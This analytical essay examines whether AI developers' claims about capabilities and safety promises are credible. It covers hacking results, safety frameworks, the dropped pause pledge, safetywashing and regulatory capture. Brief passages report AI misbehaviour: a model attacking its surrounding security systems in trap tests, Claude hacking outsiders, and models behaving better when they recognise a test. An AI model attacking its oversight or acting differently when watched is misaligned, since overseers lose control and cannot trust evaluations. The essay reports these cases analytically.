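In July Anthropic made a claim that outsiders could test much more directly. It announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, and the researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

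HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would make the hidden structure much easier to recover, but nobody had found a symmetry that an attacker could obtain until Mythos Preview did. Anthropic published code that uses it to forge signatures in HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge.

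The Hacker News (2026) initially found no independent reproduction of the attack. On 29 July, HAWK's designers confirmed it and withdrew their scheme from the competition. Their confirmation is very strong evidence because they had as much to lose as anyone by agreeing with Anthropic.

The estimated work needed to break each version fell as follows:

- HAWK-256: from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps
- HAWK-512: from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸
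- HAWK-1024: from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸²

The attack reduces the work needed to break the small version by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The two larger versions, which were meant for real use, are still far beyond any attacker's reach. Anthropic's summary that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half slightly overstates the result, because the exponents fell by 41, 28 and 37 per cent across the three versions. According to the designers, the attack roughly halves the block size, which determines how hard its main step is.

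Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that HAWK was not completely broken. A person reached similar results later the same week. So Mythos Preview completed work that people had mostly done already, though it did so before any person. Anthropic had said from the start that the attack affected no system in use.

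Anthropic announced a second result alongside the one on HAWK, and it is less certain. Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by an estimated 200 to 800 times. Nobody can run the full attack because it needs an impossible amount of data. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the result was correct.

There is less evidence of the harm that Anthropic feared in April than of the ability. As of September, nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patches. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, largely with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Restricting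 Mythos Preview may have helped prevent something worse, but as with GPT-2, the absence of a disaster can't show whether it did.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the top tier in its rules for dangerous models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it had. Astra was the first model to get this rating, which requires either of two abilities:

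- finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and writing working attacks on them, without human help
- devising a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carrying it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI both set this threshold and judged that Astra had crossed it, but it published a fair amount of evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Quoting only the perfect score therefore overstates Astra's ability, though Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened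 browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The rating cost OpenAI something, because it delayed Astra's release and put up with safeguards that interrupt legitimate work. It also had something to sell. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders within days of announcing the delay. Here danger worked as advertising quite directly, since a security manager who had just read about Astra was the natural customer. (Defenders had also been complaining for some time that ordinary models refused to help them.)

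The outside checks reached slightly different conclusions. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This was a real reason to doubt the rating, which depends on hardened targets.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the newer model's median run as 15.4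 hours and $168. The five hours in the headline was its fastest run. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

The institute says its results support the Critical rating, and they do, with one exception. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. An attack that starts from inside does not quite meet OpenAI's definition, which describes a start-to-finish attack. The network also had no security staff watching it, so the test could not show whether a model would be detected. Irregular and the institute may have meant different things by "hardened". The institute plans to test the next version of Zero Energy separately from outside and from a foothold.

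None of this tests OpenAI's reassuring claims. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of improper hacking requests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that, in tests with traps based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The institute switched the safeguards off to measure ability, so its result is evidence that Astra is dangerous if misused, but not evidence of how well OpenAI prevents misuse.

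### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a rival who stood to gain from the mistake, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

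GPT-5 had done something useful by tracking down obscure papers, but it had not done what Weil said it had. The error came to light quickly because the claim referred to a specific public list, and the list's keeper was paying attention.

Weil's claim was false when he made it, but a claim like it would have been unremarkable nine months later. By July 2026 Google's researchers had used Gemini to solve several Erdős problems that really were open, and OpenAI's had used GPT to settle the unit distance conjecture, a particularly hard one. Anthropic reported both results in its HAWK announcement, and it had no obvious reason to flatter two competitors. The results count against treating the episode as proof that language models can't do original mathematics.

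### Forecasts with dates

Company heads have also made forecasts, and the deadlines for some have passed. In the best-known forecast, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic sells a coding tool, so the forecast also gave people a reason to buy one.

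In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code by September, but most of the industry was nowhere near that share by then. In October Google, which had not been slow to adopt AI, put its own share at nearly half. Amodei said the same month that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He had not limited it that way in March, and in January 2026 Anthropic gave *Fortune* a company-wide figure of 70 to 90 per cent. The forecast was wrong about the industry but roughly right, perhaps a few months early, about Anthropic, whose staff used the tools most. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work, as Amodei partly acknowledged in March when he said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

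| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong; models still trailed skilled people on long projects |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, chiefly for programmers; the change in output was hard to see |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, close at Anthropic |
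| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Wrong for the industry; true of some engineers at leading developers |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out novel insights will likely arrive | End of 2026 | Right; the HAWK attack and the unit distance conjecture both qualify |

Most of these forecasts predicted dates that were too early, an error that suits someone raising money. But optimism would produce the same pattern, and founders of AI companies are presumably more optimistic than most people.

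Words such as "may" and "could" make some forecasts very hard to score. The deadline for Amodei's botnet warning falls between March and September 2027, but he said only that a swarm of agents could take over the internet by then. If the takeover doesn't happen, he can fairly reply that it could have. A forecast of how often models will succeed at a named test would be much easier to check.

### What the cases can't show

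These cases are famous because people fought over them, and hundreds of duller claims, both right and wrong, are missing. Because the cases aren't a random sample of what developers have said, they can't show how often developers are right in general.

Some developers' claims have held up and others have not, so the record does not justify dismissing them all or believing them all. Critics dismissed Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's hacking ability as hype, but government testers then confirmed that ability. OpenAI's staff announced mathematical discoveries on the Erdős problems that a single well-informed reader could refute. Claims about what a model had already done were easier to settle than forecasts, especially when the developer released something that outsiders could run or look up. Motive was much less useful for judging the claims, since both companies stood to gain from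 being believed.

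## When does a developer's safety promise tell a buyer or the public anything?

HAWK's designers could check Anthropic's attack by working through it themselves. A claim that a model is safe is harder to check because it is mostly about what will not happen. Developers also use safety work, promises and warnings to win customers, staff, investors and political favour, a practice known as safety marketing. This marketing may be truthful, but readers can't tell from a statement alone whether a firm has done the work, because a firm that hasn't can publish the same statement.

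### Why safety is hard to sell honestly

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less, and in the extreme case nobody can sell a good car for what it is worth.

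A car buyer finds out within a few months whether the car is any good, but buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) called these "credence goods", and protection against rare disasters is a good example. Suppose one AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. The first gets through a year without an accident 99.9 per cent of the time and the second 99 per cent. A year without an accident therefore barely helps a buyer tell which model is safer, because it is only about 1.01 times as likely with the first model, even though the second is ten times as dangerous.

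Customers can judge some kinds of safety, such as whether a model deletes their files. A firm can earn a good reputation for those and neglect the kinds whose failures nobody notices until they have done harm. Most victims of a catastrophe wouldn't be customers, so customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent one.

### What makes a promise informative

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) offers a partial answer. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can learn something from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get. By the same reasoning, a safety promise is informative only if a firm loses more by making it when it is false than when it is true. Spence's degree is a costly signal, an act that would be too burdensome to be worthwhile if the claim behind it were untrue. A statement that the speaker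 loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false, is cheap talk.

Suppose buyers would pay $100 million for a careful firm's model and $60 million for a careless firm's. Half the firms are careful, so buyers who can't tell them apart pay $80 million. Careful firms spend $20 million on safety.

Now suppose firms promise to submit each model to an outside test and to delay any model that fails. Each delay costs the firm $50 million. A careful firm's models fail 20 per cent of the time, and a careless firm's fail 90 per cent of the time.

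| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if buyers can't tell them apart | $60m | $80m |
| Expected cost of delay under the promise | $10m | $45m |
| Profit if it makes the promise and buyers believe it | $70m | $55m |
| Profit if it stays quiet and buyers assume the worst | $40m | $60m |

Without the promise, the careless firm earns more, and the careful one is tempted to cut its safety work. When firms can make the promise, the careful firm does best by making it and the careless firm does best by staying quiet, so buyers can believe it. They couldn't rely on an advertisement saying "we put safety first" in the same way, because both firms could run it for the same price.

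The result depends on outsiders running the test. If firms grade themselves, and a careless firm fails its own model only 30 per cent of the time, its expected cost of delay drops to $15 million. It then earns $85 million by making the promise and $60 million by staying quiet, so it promises too, and buyers can't tell it from a careful firm. In this example, buyers can no longer learn anything from the promise once a careless firm's chance of having to delay falls below 80 per cent.

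### Promises that developers write and grade

The most elaborate promises are safety frameworks, in which developers publish rules for testing their models and for what they will do if the models prove dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The policy required Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became able to do certain dangerous things, such as help with a biological weapon.

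The developer usually chooses the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for the first time. That same month, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, sensibly, that the main danger came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, and that they were more likely to get that access by bypassing the safeguards than through theft. A post from that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, took a less charitable view of the company's conduct. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a badly drafted rule or weakening one it's about to break.

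The revisions have since become more frequent. Anthropic (2026) reports that it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by 8 July. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

A goal can be useful even when the developer grades itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one fairly specific goal, which was to build an internal method at least as good at getting past the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders it pays rewards for doing so. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared success on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run between April and September. Readers can at least see what the company compared, though it chose the comparison and judged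 the outcome itself.

In an outside study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that developers made to the Biden administration starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so some of the eleven may protect their weights well without disclosing it.

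Precise promises can also be impossible to check from outside. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superhuman AI. Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in *Fortune* that the team doing this research never came close to getting that much, according to people familiar with the team. The public learned this only because insiders talked after OpenAI had broken up the team.

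### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause training, in addition to safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell too far behind. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism.

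Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its tests could no longer show that the risk of helping with biological weapons was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. A laboratory trial had not settled the matter.
- Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

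The new policy also cited a collective action problem, the developers' common argument that if a careful firm stops alone, careless firms will carry on without it.

If rivals pull ahead during a pause, a failed test in the earlier example might cost the firm $250 million instead of $50 million. Even a careful firm, which fails 20 per cent of the time, would then expect to lose $50 million by making the promise. That is more than the $40 million buyers would add to the price, so the firm would do better to stay quiet. One would therefore expect a careful firm under enough competition to drop the promise, as would a careless firm that never meant to keep it.

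Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have been obliged to slow down or stop. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. His account shows a flaw in self-graded promises that is missing from Spence's argument. A promise is more impressive when a bad result would have serious consequences for the developer, but those consequences also give the people who judge the result more reason to get it wrong.

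Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked because, as Williams and Freund point out, it always had an escape clause. From the second version, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also writes that he doesn't believe any frontier developer will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he's right, the promise could never have distinguished careful firms from careless ones. According to Anthropic, the situation it feared, in which it stopped and others didn't, had not yet arisen, so nobody saw the promise tested.

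Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up with them. It would lose relatively little by delaying in either situation, so the promise is weaker evidence of how much it would give up.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company won't follow. They worry that other developers will copy the retreat without the new risk reports that came with it. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for regulation, and its lobbying is a fair test of whether it believes that explanation.

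Others were angrier. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any developer's safety promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, said he had never believed in the policy and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong asked where he had said so beforehand.

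The pledge did change how the company behaved. Karnofsky credits it with getting many departments to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, despite the costs and the complaints from customers whose harmless requests were also blocked. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that the goal was public and had the leadership's support. A promise can therefore improve a firm's behaviour without giving outsiders a good reason to believe it, though outsiders can test the filters by trying to get past them.

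### The race to the top

Amodei has a broader answer to the lemons problem. He thinks a company that behaves responsibly can make its competitors do the same, which he calls a "race to the top". According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), other firms can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and recruits prefer a responsible employer. Amodei says he asks recruits who accept Anthropic's offer to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

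There is decent evidence that frameworks spread this way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union later wrote requirements for them into law or official codes. The claim about recruits rests on Amodei's word, and he is not a neutral judge of why people join his company.

However, recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They can compare published frameworks but not how honestly two firms apply them. The race should therefore work best for visible practices, and a company could win it by publishing excellent documents. The race can also weaken safety commitments. If rivals copied Anthropic's framework because Anthropic had one, they may also copy its decision to drop the pause.

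Amodei admits that the race works better if the responsible company is in front, but that a company that gets in front speeds up the whole field. The argument for being in front can thus justify nearly any commercial success as good for safety. It would be more convincing if Amodei said in advance what would show that the strategy had failed, such as rivals' safeguards not improving for a given number of years.

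In October Amodei offered a different kind of evidence when replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic for, among other things, $500 billion in computing deals and the weaker scaling policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Amodei listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially, including using strict biological filters, delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular. He conceded that the company had handled some things badly, including a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders.

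Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to accept them. The sacrifices are still better evidence than slogans, since a firm that cared only about money would have had less reason to make them. But they are evidence of sincerity more than of skill, because a firm can give up a great deal of revenue for safeguards that don't work.

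### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, along with people who want AI paused and people who want it built as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, saying that they "disagree on almost everything". No single financial interest can explain the list. Some signatories do have a financial interest, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open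 models, and Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company. Most of the others gave up little by signing, so the signatures alone are weak evidence for the charges, which still need checking.

The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges. It says the company did so "quietly", but in February Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, and Kaplan discussed it with *TIME*. The charge of racing is harder to judge. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush out a safe AI before a rival finishes an unsafe one. He proposes legal speed limits on self-improving AI and notes that Anthropic already lets evaluators work inside the company. He also rejects a halt, so he and the signatories disagree about whether anyone should be building this technology now.

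A developer can keep a promise to lead the industry on safety and still be unsafe, because the promise is only about being safer than its competitors. A buyer choosing between two chatbots needs to know which developer is more careful, but the public also needs to know whether the most careful one is careful enough.

Amodei's essay also announced a delay, which is a bigger sacrifice than a promise. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (CNN, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. No published rule seems to have forced either step, which is some evidence against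 the view that Anthropic would never slow down after dropping the pledge.

But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. Investors may have taken it as a sign of a very powerful model, or they may have liked the caution. Either way, a careless firm that expected the same reaction could have afforded the same delay. Nolan also notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers, Anthropic's former allies, so the company had reason to repair its reputation. Losing six weeks of training has a real but modest cost for a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

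### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Developers also support their claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for models. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, examined what these scores measure. The researchers combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and similar skills into a single capability score, and did this for dozens of language models. They then measured the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

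Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Larger models simply know more and understand questions better. Some measures of social bias had little relation to capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

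"Safetywashing" means presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. When scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a high score is a poor signal, in Spence's sense, that a developer made any special effort, because a careless firm gets one just by building its next, larger model. The score may still measure something worthwhile, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users.

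In 2025, Ren and another group of colleagues built a better test of honesty, the MASK benchmark. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest. A newer problem is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, even a well-designed one. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that its models may do this more often than the company believes.

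### When a false claim can cost money

Liability can make a claim informative even if outsiders don't test every model. If courts punish only false claims, a careless firm risks a fine for making a claim that a careful firm can make safely. In the earlier example, the careless firm gained $25 million by bluffing when it graded itself. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $250 million to make bluffing unprofitable on average.

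The first American penalties were much smaller. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, settled its first cases of "AI washing", or misleading claims about the use of AI. The investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data and machine learning to choose investments, and the regulator found that it didn't. These claims were about ability, and they were easy to judge because the regulator could check whether the software existed.

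On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own state courts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they rely on consumer protection laws and accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults. They say ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, made the safety claim part of the complaint, arguing that OpenAI says ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot coaches people towards suicide.

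OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding to them, though "no system can be perfect". It also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The courts have not yet decided whether the states are right. The attorneys general also gain politically from suing an unpopular technology company over harm to children, and all but one of the eight are Republicans.

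The sums could be large enough to matter. Newsroom America reports that the same legal approach had won $942 million from Meta, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own frameworks, but it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would probably hurt a company with Anthropic's revenue less than the embarrassment would.

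Liability works best for harms that have already happened to identifiable people. A court can hear evidence about what ChatGPT told a teenager, but it can't easily decide whether a developer has made a future catastrophe unlikely enough. Companies can also reduce their legal exposure by promising less. Anthropic's safety roadmap, for example, sets public goals that the company says are "not hard commitments", so missing one would not necessarily mean the company had lied.

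## Can safety rules protect established firms from rivals?

Courts and outside tests can hold a careless firm accountable for a false promise. But obeying rules costs money, and a large firm can usually afford it more easily than a small one. In September, Sacks accused the chief executives of seeking regulatory capture. Economists have studied regulatory capture for half a century, mostly in industries other than AI.

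### Why a firm might want regulation

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) describes how a government can help an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Stigler gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US agency that had not allowed a single new airline onto the main routes since it was created in 1938. He thought industries tend to get the rules they want because each firm has a lot at stake, while each voter loses only a little and may never notice.

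Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He prefers general laws against fraud and negligence, which no single industry can easily shape. But Stigler was describing a tendency, and he acknowledged that some regulation simply hurts the industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

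Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how self-interested firms can profit from rules that other people sincerely support. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed the bans because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

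Self-interested supporters of a rule often care most about details that its sincere supporters aren't watching. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes how environmentalists and eastern US producers of high-sulphur coal came to support the same rule. It pushed new power stations to install scrubbers, which clean the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal. The rule protected the market for eastern coal, and Ackerman and Hassler argued that there were much cheaper ways to get clean air.

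In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who want barriers to competition as the bootleggers. Andreessen invests in start-ups, so he has a stake too. Amodei could belong to both groups, because he could sincerely fear AI and also profit from rules that hold back his competitors.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) shows when a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds $1 to what a large firm spends on each subscription and $3 to what its smaller rivals spend. If the rivals' costs set the market price, the price rises by about $3, and the large firm earns $2 more on every subscription it still sells. Its total profit rises as long as the higher price doesn't drive away too many customers. Unlike selling below cost to bankrupt a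 competitor, this strategy can be profitable immediately, and it doesn't require rivals to close.

Readers can check whether a proposed AI rule fits this theory without knowing anyone's motives. The rule has to cost rivals more than it costs the large firm, and those rivals have to affect the market price.

### What a revenue threshold changes

Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they don't grow much with the size of the firm. A developer needs lawyers and test engineers for its safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table shows a hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year as a share of revenue, first under a rule that covers every firm and then under one that covers only firms with more than $500 million in revenue.

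| Yearly revenue | Rule for everyone | Rule above $500m |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without a threshold, the rule could easily put the smallest firm out of business while barely affecting the largest. The threshold prevents this by exempting the smallest firms. The rule still costs a firm just above the threshold 1 per cent of its revenue, a hundred times the share the largest firm pays, but a cost of that size rarely decides whether a firm survives.

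A threshold can also discourage growth. A firm with a 20 per cent profit margin would need $25 million in extra sales to earn back the $5 million, so it might put off crossing the threshold. This is unlikely to hold back a successful frontier developer for long. Anthropic's revenue, for example, was already about five times the threshold before it grew thirteenfold in a year.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), both laws require these developers to publish safety frameworks, but New York requires reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 also limits its most expensive duty, a yearly independent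 audit starting in 2028, to large frontier developers. A recurring audit is probably closer to the $5 million example than publishing a document is, so exempting small firms from audits matters more than exempting them from publishing.

Amodei relies on these thresholds to answer the charge of regulatory capture. In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, he wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. The exemption is nearly complete, but anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents, whatever their revenue. The law's fines apply only to large developers.

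The exemption for low-revenue companies can leave dangerous models outside the rules. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a dangerous model while it had no revenue. Lawmakers could address this by counting spending as well as revenue, but the rules would then apply to some of the challengers the exemption is supposed to protect.

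Thresholds based on the model create a different problem. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that as the frontier moves, a threshold that covers only the best models today will later cover ordinary ones, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. He would regulate the company instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has published a similar proposal to cover large developers at the frontier, partly so that officials could learn about the whole business. A revenue threshold is more stable than a computing threshold, though inflation gradually lowers it in real terms unless lawmakers adjust it.

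### Where protection could survive

A threshold helps small firms much less if a rule makes them wait. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month and must wait three months for a regulator to approve its only model. The delay costs it $60 million, twelve times the compliance bill in the earlier example. An established firm facing the same wait can keep selling last year's model.

Several of Amodei's proposals move in this direction. In a June essay covered by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under the policy framework Anthropic (2026) published the same month, frontier developers would answer to an agency "with the authority to act on the results"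 of their tests.

The United States once regulated airlines in two separate ways. The board that Stigler criticised decided whether the market needed another airline, while the FAA decided whether aircraft and their operators were safe. In 1978 Congress removed most controls on entry but kept the safety rules, and many new airlines followed. Safety approval therefore doesn't have to keep new firms out. It is more likely to do so if officials can also consider whether another competitor is desirable, or if they work slowly.

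Drug regulation is a less encouraging precedent. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that small firms' research became much less productive, while large firms suffered less and gained sales because they faced less competition. Peltzman compared the years before and after the law, so the decline may have had other causes, and some of the missing drugs presumably didn't work. Even so, the 1962 requirement resembles pre-release approval of AI models more than any law about publishing a safety framework does.

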